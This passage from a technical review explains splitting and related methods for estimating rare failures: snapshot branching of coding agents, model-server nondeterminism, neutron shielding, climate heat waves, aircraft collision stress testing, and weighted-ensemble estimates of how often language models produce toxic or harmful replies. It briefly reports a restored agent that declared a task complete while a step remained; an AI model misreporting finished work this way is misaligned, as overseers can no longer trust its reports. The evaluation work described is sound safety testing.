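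Two features of Planarian would violate the condition on a clone. First, after a rollback, the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a note about it. This helps an agent do better on its next attempt, but an uninterrupted run would contain no such memory, so a tester has to restore the old conversation instead. Second, Planarian blocks requests that it can't undo. If deleting a cloud backup is one of these, the failure that the tester wants to measure cannot occur. It is safer to run an imitation of the cloud service inside the sandbox, where an ordinary snapshot saves its state.

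One of the Planarian experiments suggests that saving alone may affect an agent. The agent played three computer games, and Guo and colleagues suspected that taking snapshots might shift the timing of the frames. They added a version that took snapshots but never used them, and it scored higher than the version without snapshots. The difference may be due to chance. A tester with a similar setup should take snapshots in every run, or check that runs with and without them fail equally often.

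### Branches against fresh attempts on Terminal-Bench

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, asked whether an agent solves more tasks by continuing from promising snapshots than by starting again. They ran five medium-difficulty tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with five seeds each and a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Both methods had one million tokens per seed. The restarting method used them for three fresh attempts. The snapshot method made one attempt, saved full snapshots along the way, and started up to two new agents from the states that looked most promising.

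Fresh attempts solved 17 of the 25 cases and branching solved 6. The paper has not been peer reviewed and covers only five selected tasks. One of its two authors works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they used, so the result at least runs against his employer's interest.

Graviet and Shah give four reasons why branching did worse. The first attempt and its branches had to share one budget, and many branches ran out of tokens. The signs used to pick a state, such as edited files and completed tests, were poor measures of real progress. Restored states often contained a plausible mistake, which the new agent built on. Each new agent also received the machine without the conversation, so it had to rediscover what the previous agent had learned. One new agent used about 190,000 tokens, whereas a successful fresh attempt at the same kind of work took about 90,000.

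This is weak evidence about the value of branching for estimation. Solving a task takes only one success, however probable, while an estimate requires the probability itself. Success was also far from rare here. If the three attempts were alike and independent, 17 out of 25 corresponds to a success rate of about one in three per attempt, which 100 ordinary attempts would measure with a relative error of about 15%.

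The agent in each branch started with an empty conversation and a token budget that depended on how the experimenters had divided the total. The branches were therefore also not clones in the sense that splitting requires, because a clone keeps its parent's conversation and has the same number of tokens left.

The mistakes that survived a restore matter for splitting because they suggest that the saved state can largely decide the outcome. If it does, a tester learns little more from ten clones of one state than from one. A result in *SPROUT* also suggests this. When the researchers continued GPT-5.6 Luna's failed attempts from selected snapshots without any hint, the total solved, including first attempts, was 49.6% of 113 tasks. In another experiment, the same model solved 52 tasks, or 46%, on first attempts alone. If first attempts solved the same number in both experiments, the unguided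 branches solved only about four of the 61 remaining tasks.

With hints, the share rose to 85.8%, compared with 68.1% for four fresh attempts, and Liu and colleagues needed fewer than half the tokens. The model wrote each hint as a new first turn after reading reports on why earlier attempts had failed. But these hints make success more likely than in an ordinary continuation, so a tester can't use such branches to estimate how often the agent succeeds or fails without hints.

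Graviet and Shah also built a task in which the important progress was stored in a database outside the project's version control. Starting from the same point with 200,000 tokens left, agents given a full snapshot succeeded in four of five cases, while agents given only the changed source files never succeeded. In the one failure with a full snapshot, the new agent had the database but overlooked a remaining step and declared the task complete. Both results fit the requirement that a snapshot for splitting should contain the machine and the conversation.

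### Why model servers give different answers

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most probable token, yet repeating a request often gives a different reply. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the explanation that Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab gave in 2025. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. The calculation can repeat exactly for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests are in it.

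Such a difference matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. Rounding then decides which one ranks first, and every later token may change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite measurements published in 2025 by Jiayi Yuan and colleagues. Replies at temperature zero varied with batch size and hardware when the model calculated with 16-bit numbers, which have only two or three significant digits.

The same request can receive different answers even when it is the only one on the server. Servers often keep their intermediate results for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. The server then processes fewer tokens in one pass, which also changes the rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with single requests sent one after another. The effect matters for splitting because all clones of a state share a long beginning.

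Setting a seed doesn't solve the problem, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1, none of four replies matched the original. On their own server, all 34 repeated calls and both repeated episodes matched exactly. Four calls are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

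Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to rewrite the calculations so that the result does not depend on the batch, but the rewritten calculations are slower. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), 11 requests ran at once, and only one needed a reproducible answer. The server's output still fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. SGLang, a widely used server program, offers an optional deterministic mode, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that such modes remain noticeably slower. A later method pads the batches to fixed shapes so that the ordinary fast calculations give repeatable results. According to *CoRun* (2026), it produces 15% to 324% more output than the batch-independent calculations.

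### Branching with a server that does not repeat itself

Without such a mode, a tester can't return to the middle of an episode by asking the model the same questions again. Even if each reply had a 99% chance of coming back unchanged, an episode of 100 calls would repeat completely only 37% of the time. One different command early on can lead to different files and a different conversation. A replay must therefore use recorded replies.

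Branching from a snapshot doesn't require the server to reproduce earlier replies, because the conversation up to the crossing is stored as text and each clone requests only new replies. At a temperature above zero, the clones diverge on their own if a hosted server draws fresh random numbers for each request. On a private server with a fixed seed, the clones would send identical first requests and could receive identical replies, so the tester has to send a new seed with each clone.

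An agent that runs at temperature zero is harder to test by splitting because its clones differ only through rounding and any randomness in the tools, so many of them will be near duplicates. Raising the temperature would make the clones differ more, but the estimate would then apply to the changed agent rather than the original.

The model's replies must have the same distribution in clones as in uninterrupted runs, and server load could change that distribution. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary across batch sizes and types of graphics processor. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied enough to affect the text. This variation is harmless if it raises probabilities as often as it lowers them. It is not known whether a heavier load makes any particular agent more or less likely to fail.

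As with the driving simulators, splitting changes the load from stage to stage. The first stage sends short, unrelated conversations, and the later stages send many long ones that share their beginnings. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the server software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, and reuse of earlier results was one of the causes. A tester should therefore keep the software, hardware and number of simultaneous requests the same in every stage.

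A deterministic server mode removes the effect of load, provided it also covers the reuse of earlier results. If each clone gets a new seed, the replies still vary as they should, but their probabilities no longer depend on how many other clones are running.

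## Splitting carried out in simulators that can be copied

Researchers have used splitting on systems as small as a neutron, whose state is six numbers, and as large as a climate model with about 100,000 variables. Determinism is a bigger obstacle than size, because many climate models are deterministic and exact clones of one state never diverge in them.

### Neutrons that get past a shield

Kahn and Harris devised splitting for simulated particles, which are very easy to copy. A simulated neutron flies straight until it hits an atom, which either absorbs it or sends it off in a new direction with a new energy. Its future depends only on where the last collision took place (three numbers) and on its direction and energy afterwards (three more).

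*Adaptive multilevel splitting for Monte Carlo particle transport* (Louvin, Dumonteil and colleagues, 2017) adds AMS to TRIPOLI-4, a program that simulates radiation. The program stores every collision of every neutron, so AMS can start a clone from any collision. The clones' later flights and collisions use new random numbers, so the clones separate at once.

One test used a box of helium ten centimetres wide, with a neutron source in one corner and a detector in the opposite one. A thick cylinder of boron separated them, and neutrons in the cylinder travelled less than half a centimetre on average between collisions. The researchers tried two level functions: the inverse of the distance to the detector, and a precomputed map that accounted for the neutrons' direction and energy and showed the routes around the boron. Each calculation took 48 hours, and AMS started with 10,000 neutrons per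 run.

| Method | Share discarded per round | Estimated flux at the detector | Relative error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | – | 3.86 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13.5% | 1 |
| AMS, distance | 0.01% | 4.32 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.45% | 9 |
| AMS, distance | 5% | 4.18 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99% | 187 |
| AMS, computed map | 0.01% | 4.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.80% | 55 |
| AMS, computed map | 10% | 4.17 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36% | 1,385 |

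A gain of 1,385 means that crude Monte Carlo would need 1,385 times as much computing time to reach the same error. Discarding one neutron per round produced the two smallest gains. It gave the smallest error for a given number of completed runs, but each run took so many rounds that only 68 or 105 finished in the time available, compared with 6,000 to 8,000 in the other two settings.

The crude estimate agrees with the others, but its 13.5% error is too large to detect a bias of, say, 15%. Comparing the two level functions is a more sensitive check, because their best estimates agree to within 1%.

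In a second test, neutrons travelled through three metres of water. Crude Monte Carlo was more efficient than AMS over the first 70 centimetres, because plenty of neutrons got that far. At 160 centimetres, AMS was about 1,000 times more efficient. Beyond that, crude Monte Carlo could no longer estimate the flux, so it couldn't be used to check the AMS results.

The third test measured the total energy that each photon from a sodium source deposits in a detector. A photon can deposit some energy, leave the detector and come back, so the total depends on its whole history. AMS still matched the crude result because it never replaces a photon that has reached the detector, so each photon's deposits add up as they would in an ordinary run.

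### Harmful text from a language model

A language model draws each token from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. If the prompt, model and sampling settings are fixed, the unfinished text is the full state, and a clone is a copy of that text that continues with new random draws. (An agent that uses tools also needs its sandbox.)

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used this to estimate how often a model writes something harmful. Weighted Ensemble was originally a method for simulating how proteins bind. It is a close relative of splitting that copies at fixed points in time instead of at level crossings:

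1. Start N texts from the same prompt and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every text to the next checkpoint, for example a fixed number of tokens later.
3. Sort the texts into bins according to some sign of how likely they are to end badly.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its texts, with chances proportional to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the texts drawn.
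5. Repeat from step 2 until the texts are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

Suppose one of eight texts looks alarming and the other seven look harmless. Each bin gets four places. The alarming text now has four copies with a weight of 1/32 each, and the four texts drawn from the other bin have a weight of 7/32 each. If one of the alarming copies is the only text that ends up harmful, the estimate is 1/32.

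This estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins that depends only on what the texts contain so far, the same condition as in AMS. If a bin has total weight W and n places, a text of weight w fills nw/W of them on average. Each place carries weight W/n, so the text's expected weight after redrawing is still w. Redrawing therefore doesn't change the expected harmful weight, and neither does extending the texts, since the model uses its ordinary probabilities.

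In the first experiment, TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, continued a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room. A separate program scored the stories for toxicity. The researchers did about 40 runs for each way of forming the bins, with 14,336 stories in each run.

| Bins based on | Mean estimate and spread between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain |
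|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | (2.14 ± 7.00) × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | (1.86 ± 4.79) × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activations, then toxicity score | (1.29 ± 2.00) × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The gain here is measured by the number of stories needed, not by computing time. Weighted Ensemble did worse than crude Monte Carlo when it used only the toxicity score. The opening words of a story often show no sign of a toxic ending, so the early bins were uninformative. The researchers got better results by grouping the early texts by the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and switching to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

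Even then, the gain was modest. The spread between runs was about 1.6 times the probability, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude. With a perfect level function, AMS would have a relative error of about 3% for the same number of stories, a gain of roughly 7,000. Presumably neither the activations nor the score predicts a toxic ending well. The gain of 2.16 also comes from the best of several selected settings, and the spread is uncertain because it was measured over 40 very uneven runs.

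To check the estimates, the researchers generated 1,048,576 stories directly and obtained a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That is only 13 toxic stories, so this reference value has a relative error of about 28%. It is precise enough to confirm the order of magnitude but not to rank the methods by how close they came, although the paper reports differences from it as small as 1%. Two rival methods based on importance sampling had spreads of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.72 × 10⁻⁵. By the same calculation, their gains were about 0.5 and 0.6, so they too did worse than crude Monte Carlo on this prompt.

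The second experiment used larger models and requests for harmful content from the StrongREJECT collection. Liu and colleagues report a clear advantage over the rival methods, but for Llama-3.1-8B the comparison with crude Monte Carlo is less favorable. The table compares the spread of their best method's estimates, over five runs of 1,024 replies, with the spread that crude Monte Carlo would have with the same number of replies.

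| Type of request | Probability from 10,000 direct replies | Spread, Weighted Ensemble | Spread, crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Only the rarest of the three shows a gain, and five runs is a small sample. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, since splitting can save little at rates of several per cent.

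Weighted Ensemble also lets testers score the same texts again if the definition of harm changes after a safety experiment, because every text comes from the original model and carries a weight. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, the directly measured probability rose from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Weighted Ensemble estimated 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ from its existing texts with one set of bins. The importance-sampling methods gave about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ because they had concentrated on texts that met the old definition.

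Not every method that continues copied text is a form of splitting. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut a finished story at some token, let the model write a new ending, and then accept or reject the new version. Repeating this thousands of times produces a chain of stories that leans towards a chosen extreme, such as text that is very hard to read. The researchers run several chains that lean by different amounts and combine them to recover the original probabilities. (Parulekar and Liu have applied adaptive splitting to a model's activations, which involves no half-finished text at all.)

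### Heat waves in a deterministic climate model

Climate models routinely write restart files, because a simulation of several centuries has to be divided into many separate jobs. Splitting can copy these saved states, but exact copies would all produce the same weather.

Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, solved this by disturbing each copy very slightly. They wanted to know how often the average temperature over Western Europe stays far above normal for 90 days. They ran Plasim, a simplified global climate model, in a permanent summer without a daily cycle.

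Their algorithm clones simulations at fixed times instead of when they reach a level. Every eight simulated days, it gives each of 512 simulations a weight that grows exponentially with the temperature over Europe during those eight days. The weights average 1, and the number of copies each simulation gets is, on average, equal to its weight. A simulation with weight 2.3 gets two copies with probability 0.7 and three with probability 0.3, while one with weight 0.3 ends with probability 0.7. After small adjustments to keep the total at 512, the resulting simulations continue. At the end, the researchers reweight the results to correct for having favored hot simulations.

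After each round of copying, the program randomly changes the surface pressure by a relative amount of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the differences between the clones grow. Once they have grown by a factor of about 10,000, the clones have different weather.

Six experiments of about 182 simulated years each gave return times (the average wait until an event occurs) of up to one to ten million years. An ordinary 1,000-year simulation contained one 90-day heat wave more than 2 °C above normal, while one of the experiments produced several hundred.

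Ragone and colleagues checked their estimates against the ordinary simulation, and the two agreed for return times between 10 and 300 years. They also tested the algorithm on a simple random process and compared it with a simulation 160 times as long. The results agreed closely up to return times of 5 × 10⁷ time units and to within about 10% for return times up to ten times that. The climate model estimates for heat waves rarer than once in 300 years have no direct check, and their error bars come from the spread of only three or four experiments.

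### Copying before the event begins

A tiny difference has time to grow over 90 days, but a rainstorm can end before the difference becomes large. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, studied this problem in Lorenz-96, a toy model of the atmosphere with 40 variables on a ring and waves travelling around it. One time unit stands for about five days, and a wave peak passes each point about every two units. The extreme events are unusually high peaks at one point.

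The researchers added random forcing of adjustable strength to the equations, so that a clone could receive new random numbers after the copy. They ran ordinary AMS with 128 simulations of six time units each and made 896 replacements, one at a time. These replacements multiply the estimate by (1 − 1/128)⁸⁹⁶, or about 0.0009, so the method can reach events about 1,000 times rarer than those in the first 128 simulations.

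The method worked well with strong forcing. The researchers pooled 56 repetitions, which took 340,000 time units in total, and obtained accurate return times of up to ten million units. They checked these against a separate direct simulation, which provided the equivalent of 51 million time units because all 40 points on the ring have the same statistics.

Ordinary AMS failed with weak forcing, which is closer to how weather and climate models behave. It copies a simulation when the wave first rises above the current level, which is just before the peak, so the clones passed through nearly the same peak as their parent and separated only afterwards. Finkel and O'Gorman point out that Lestang and colleagues had the same problem in a turbulent flow, where passing eddies caused brief surges of pressure on an object.

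Their remedy is to copy the parent some time before it crosses the level, which gives the new random numbers time to take effect. They call the method TEAMS, for "trying early" AMS. But "one time unit before the first crossing" is not a stopping time, because it depends on the parent's later crossing, which a clone started at that moment may not repeat. TEAMS therefore runs the clone and adds it to the population only if it crosses the level. Otherwise, the algorithm rejects the clone and counts the parent once more.

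The rejection step keeps the population from filling up with runs that never reached the level. Simulating the rejected clones takes some of the computing time, and the total gain over direct simulation was about a factor of ten.

The copy must be made early enough for the clone to diverge from its parent, but late enough for the clone to remain more likely than a fresh run to reach an extreme. The tent map, for example, is a one-line chaotic system that doubles the distance between neighbouring points at each step, so a difference of one thousandth needs about ten steps to spread over the whole range. A clone disturbed two steps before the parent's extreme value will nearly repeat it, while one disturbed 20 steps before no longer resembles its parent and is no more likely to be extreme than a fresh run. *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations* (2026) uses such maps to find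 the best moment. It proposes choosing the time that maximises a measure of how widely the clones spread among the extremes, and warns that rules of thumb can lose much of the possible gain.

That work concerns ensemble boosting, a related technique in which researchers pick the worst events from an ordinary simulation, disturb the model one to three weeks before each event, and see whether the event could have been worse. The technique originally produced examples of such events without estimating their probabilities. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) extends it to estimate how rare they are, using clones launched at several times before each event.

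*Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) takes TEAMS from the ring of 40 variables to a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere, applying it to extremes of temperature and daily rain. TEAMS gave usable estimates for return times of 100 to 150 years with about 20 simulated years, and for return times of 300 to 500 years with about 40. These return times are 5 to 12 times as long as the simulations, whereas for the 90-day heat waves the ratio was at least 900. The comparison is rough because the models and events differ, but it fits the explanation that short events leave clones little time to separate.

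### Which probability a disturbed clone estimates

In a deterministic simulator, the probability of an event is the share of starting states that lead to it. An uninterrupted run from a saved state has exactly one future, and a disturbed clone usually has a different one. The restore error e is the largest difference in the probability of any later event. If it is measured separately for each state, it can be as large as 1, and the earlier bound on the total error is then useless.

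The remedy still gives the right answer on average if the disturbed states are as typical as the original ones of the states that reach a given point. Some clones then miss an event that their parent would have had, others have an event that it would not have had, and the two effects balance.

Ragone and colleagues defend their disturbance with a theory of how chaotic systems with many variables respond to small changes. They assume that the theory applies to Plasim. Under its assumptions, the model's long-run statistics shift by an amount of the same order as the disturbance, here less than one part in 10,000. This is not enough for the rarest events, because the shift has to be small relative to the event's probability. A heat wave that occurs once in a million years has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per year, and an absolute error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ would be 75 times as large. Only the comparison with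 the ordinary simulation shows that the shift is small enough, and it covers return times only up to 300 years.

Finkel and O'Gorman tested the effect of noise by running Lorenz-96 for 1.28 million time units at each of five strengths of random forcing, including none. Strong forcing made extreme peaks more frequent. At strengths of 0.5 and below, the return times of even the rarest peaks agreed within their uncertainty. This is the best evidence that weak noise leaves the original probabilities nearly unchanged, though it comes from a toy model and covers only events frequent enough for direct simulation.

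It also matters which runs receive the noise. *Boosting Ensembles* distinguishes a single kick at the moment of copying from random forcing throughout the run. If the forcing acts on every run, clones satisfy the mathematical condition exactly for the noisy simulator, and the tester only has to show that the noisy simulator resembles the original. If only the clones receive kicks, they follow slightly different rules from uninterrupted runs. A tester can avoid this by kicking every run on the same schedule.

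A simple test is to repeat the whole procedure with a disturbance ten times smaller. The smaller disturbance adds little computing time, because in a chaotic system it only has to grow by one more factor of ten before the clones separate. If the two estimates differ by more than their errors, the disturbance is affecting the result.

Slightly perturbing each clone makes deterministic copies diverge only if the simulator has a continuous quantity to perturb and enough chaos to amplify the difference. A walking robot in a deterministic physics engine probably meets both conditions, although near a contact even a small shift could push one object into another. A deterministic agent that edits files has no such quantity and no such chaos, since a database record can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Changing a word in the agent's conversation would make the clones diverge, but it would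 also change the task.

### What published cases leave out

These reports can't show how often splitting fails in practice, because researchers who try it without success seldom publish the result. Published failures usually come with a remedy, as with ordinary AMS under weak forcing or the toxicity score on its own. A tester starting on a new problem should therefore expect a smaller gain than the published ones, at least at first. Published gains also don't include the work of finding a good level function. Louvin and colleagues mention that the computed map, which gave their largest gains, can be far more complicated to set up than a simple distance.

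It is less clear whether anyone has estimated a failure rate by branching a robot policy or a tool-using agent in mid-episode. Finkel and O'Gorman list air traffic control among the fields that have used AMS, so there are precedents with simulated vehicles. Liu and colleagues believe they are the first to apply Weighted Ensemble to language models, but they branched only text. Graviet and Shah branched tool-using agents in mid-episode, and SPROUT does too, but both aim to solve more tasks. Zhou and colleagues restored robot simulations to test the physics engine. None of these studies estimates how often an agent fails, though another group may have published such an estimate.

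## Returning to a mid-episode state by replaying its inputs

Many simulators that can't save their state can still repeat an episode exactly. For example, Zhou and colleagues' tool SimuGuard replayed hundreds of robot episodes bit for bit. With such a simulator, a tester can clone a run by replaying its inputs up to the chosen point instead of restoring a snapshot. A suitable software interface comes from aviation safety, where researchers used it to search for failures.

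### The seed-action simulator

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. During its development, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave the testing team prototypes only as compiled programs. The team could start a program and advance it step by step, but could not read or set its memory. The system's advice depends on that memory, because it estimates the other aircraft's path from earlier measurements and can order a climb at 2,500 feet per minute only after ordering one at 1,500. The team therefore could not have resumed an encounter from the middle just by restoring the positions and speeds of both aircraft.

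Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, got around this with what they call a seed-action simulator. It keeps its state hidden and offers three functions:

- *Initialize* puts the simulator back in a fixed starting state.
- *Step* takes a seed, uses it to draw the disturbances for one step (here the pilots' manoeuvres), and moves the simulation forward. It returns the likelihood of that draw, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which measures how close the simulation is to a failure.
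- *IsTerminal* reports whether the episode is over.

The same seeds always produce the same episode, so the list of seeds used so far can stand in for the hidden state. To return to a state, the program calls Initialize and then Step with each seed on the list. The developers only have to let the tester set the simulator's random seed. Lee and colleagues point out that replaying seeds also helps with large simulators, where collecting the state of every component is awkward.

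Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. It builds a tree of seed sequences, returns to the promising ones and tries new seeds from there. In one series of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations each, the search found near mid-air collisions in 18 encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

This 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the search favoured manoeuvres that brought the aircraft closer together. The likelihood of the worst path is not one either, because a failure rate is the total over all paths that fail. The failure rates that Lee and colleagues quote come from separate studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. For one set of about six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with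 ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with the older system.

Hidden state is still a problem for testers. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test simulated ships built from compiled models whose internal state is hidden and which may come from several developers. They, too, treat finding the most likely failure and estimating its probability as separate goals.

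### Splitting by replay

The same three functions are enough for splitting, with the miss distance as the level function. Splitting doesn't need the likelihood, because clones draw their disturbances from the ordinary distribution. The procedure is:

1. For each initial episode, draw a starting state, then a new random seed for every step. Record them all. Stop when the run crosses the first level or ends.
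2. For each clone of a run that crossed, initialize the simulator with the parent's starting state and call Step with the parent's seeds up to the crossing.
3. From there, draw new random seeds and continue until the clone crosses the next level or ends.
4. If the clone crosses, record its whole list of seeds, the inherited ones followed by its own.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each further level, and multiply the fractions as in ordinary splitting.

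Lee and colleagues used the same starting state throughout each search. An estimate made that way would apply to only one encounter, so step 1 draws a new starting state for every initial episode.

To see that the clones have the right distribution, write the state after step t as

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where uₜ is the seed for that step and F stands for the simulator and the agent together. If F is deterministic and every random draw comes from the seed, repeating the seeds u₁ to u_T leads to exactly the state s_T in which the parent crossed. Whether a run first crosses at step T depends only on the seeds up to T, so the later seeds of an uninterrupted episode are still independent and uniformly random. The clone's new seeds are too. Its future therefore has the same distribution as an uninterrupted episode's from that state. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes splitting in the same terms,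 as drawing the later part of a run's inputs again. Each offspring is then, like its parent, a sample from the distribution of input sequences that reach the level.

Because F includes the agent, a policy that samples its actions must also take its random numbers from the seed. If the agent is a language model on a server that can give different replies to the same input, the tester supplies the recorded replies up to the crossing and calls the model only after that.

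A tester can also record the disturbances themselves. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) does this in one of its two search methods, which directly chooses a pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in a car's sensors. The recording still works if a software update changes how the generator turns seeds into numbers. But this method draws disturbances from a distribution trained to cause collisions, whereas a clone must draw from the original distribution.

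Some programs can be replayed but have no level function mid-episode. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a program that computes a flight path from a complete flight plan. They could replay any sequence of seeds, but they ran the program only after the plan was complete, so there was no intermediate level at which to branch. The tester has to vary the conditions of whole episodes instead, as with simulators that draw all their randomness before the first step.

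Giving every clone unused seeds takes some care when hundreds of processes create clones at once. *An Alternative to Stride-Based RNG for Monte Carlo Transport* (2024) solves the same problem for simulated particles that produce further particles. It computes a new particle's seed from its parent's:

child's seed = hash(k, parent's seed),

where k is 1 for the first child, 2 for the second, and so on. The processes don't have to coordinate, and the whole family can be reproduced. Applied to splitting, each clone gets one such seed and derives its step seeds from it, using separate labels so that step seeds and clone seeds don't coincide. The record of a run then shrinks to the seed of its initial episode and, for each level, a clone number and the step of the crossing.

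### The cost of replay

Suppose an episode has ten stages of equal length, and the tester runs one clone per stage, each of which reaches the next level. If the clones start from snapshots, each runs for one stage-length, for a total of 10. With replay, the clone in stage k must first repeat the k − 1 stages before it, so the total is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 stage-lengths, or 5.5 times as many. For m stages the factor is (m + 1)/2, and it is the same with 1,000 clones per stage.

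The factor is lower if clones run longer after the crossing, which many do when they return to safer states. If they continue for three stage-lengths on average, the totals are 30 and 75, a factor of 2.5.

Replay adds proportionally much more computation when short continuations follow long replays. Go-Explore, a method for learning difficult video games, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) returned by restoring the emulator's state and calculated how many frames replay would have taken. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, runs given the character's position and keys finished level 1 after 58 million frames on average, but would have needed 1.5 billion with replay. For the few runs that finished level 11, the figures were 582 million and 151 billion, a factor of about 260.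 Each exploration lasted at most 400 frames, so nearly all the frames would have been replay.

A replayed clone takes only about as long as one whole episode, so splitting with replay is far from that extreme. With replay, the 6,000 runs of the earlier six-stage example take about as much computing time as 6,000 whole episodes, far fewer than the 18.5 million that crude Monte Carlo would need. This assumes that dangerous episodes last about as long as ordinary ones.

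Replay also suits AMS, because the tester can store the seeds and the level function's value at each step instead of a snapshot at every new maximum. With replay, the 1,000 initial runs and 13,800 replacements in the earlier AMS example would require simulating about 14,800 whole episodes.

If saving the state is possible but slow, or each snapshot takes up a lot of storage, the tester can save occasionally and replay from the latest snapshot. For the ten-stage example, leaving out the time for saving and restoring, the totals are:

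| Snapshots | Stage-lengths | Compared with a snapshot at every level |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | 10 | 1 |
| After every second stage | 15 | 1.5 |
| After the fifth stage only | 30 | 3 |
| None | 55 | 5.5 |

The tester can also take snapshots at moments when they are likely to be complete. PhysX loses its contact data on a restore, so a tester might save the simulation before the robot arm touches the can and replay the grasp from there, after checking that such replays reproduce the original run exactly.

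### Replays that go wrong

A single random draw outside the tester's control can make a replay diverge from the original run. Suppose two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other at step 35, which counted as a level crossing. In the replay, an uncontrolled draw makes one pilot turn a second later, and the aircraft pass 3,000 feet apart. If the tester switches to new seeds at step 35 anyway, the clone starts in an ordinary encounter and has little chance of a near collision. If a fifth of the replays diverge like this in each of five stages, the estimate is about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

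Longer replays are more likely to fail. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning out differently, a replay of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, but a replay of 10,000 steps succeeds only about 37%.

Uncontrolled random draws often come from a component that has its own generator or takes its seed from the clock. A clock seed does no harm if the program records it. *ImpCresst* (2026) describes a particle detector simulator that uses the start time in nanoseconds as its seed. It stores the generator's state at the beginning of every event so that a user can rerun that event alone.

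The order of the random draws matters as well as the seed. *Methodology for development of scientific software and test frameworks* (2022) recommends setting the seed again before each event if the generator can't save its state. A seed-action simulator sets the seed at every step, so if a graphics routine draws an extra random number, the next step still gets the right numbers. In a single long stream, the extra draw would shift every later number.

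To detect a failed replay, the tester can compute a running checksum in the original run and again in the replay:

cₜ = hash(cₜ₋₁, outputs of step t).

The outputs can be the three values that Step returns and the agent's action. Each checksum includes the one before, so a difference at any step will almost certainly still show at the crossing. Checking along the way lets the tester stop a failed replay early and find the step where it diverged. The level function alone is a poor check because two different routes can lead to the same value. If a simulator rounds differently from run to run, the checksums would differ on every replay, so the tester has to compare the values themselves within a small tolerance.

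Discarding the replays that don't match can bias the estimate if some parents are harder to replay than others. Suppose half of the runs that crossed a level did so in light traffic, where every replay matches, and half in heavy traffic, where an uncontrolled random draw causes 80% of replays to fail. The chance of reaching the next level is 0.02 in light traffic and 0.18 in heavy traffic, so the true factor is 0.10. If the tester replays every parent equally often and discards the mismatches, only a sixth of the remaining clones start in heavy traffic. The estimated factor is then 0.047, less than half the true value.

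The tester can avoid this by replaying each parent until it has its full number of clones. In heavy traffic that takes five attempts per clone on average.

If noise enters at every step, an exact match may never occur. The tester can then repeat the simulation with the parent's seeds until a run crosses the level again, by any route, and start the clone from that crossing. This is valid if the uncontrolled noise is independent of the seeds and has the same distribution in every attempt, because the noise in the accepted run then has the right distribution given the seeds and the crossing. In the icy-road example, this would put 34% of the clones on ice, which is the correct share, instead of 1%.

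The tester can't limit the number of attempts without risking the same bias as before. If an attempt uses up the parent's seeds without crossing, it must continue with extra seeds, which the tester chooses before the first attempt and reuses in every attempt. The average number of attempts can be as high as one divided by the probability of reaching the level from the start, the same as for crude Monte Carlo. The method is therefore practical only if the seeds largely determine whether a run crosses.

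### Reaching a similar state by another route

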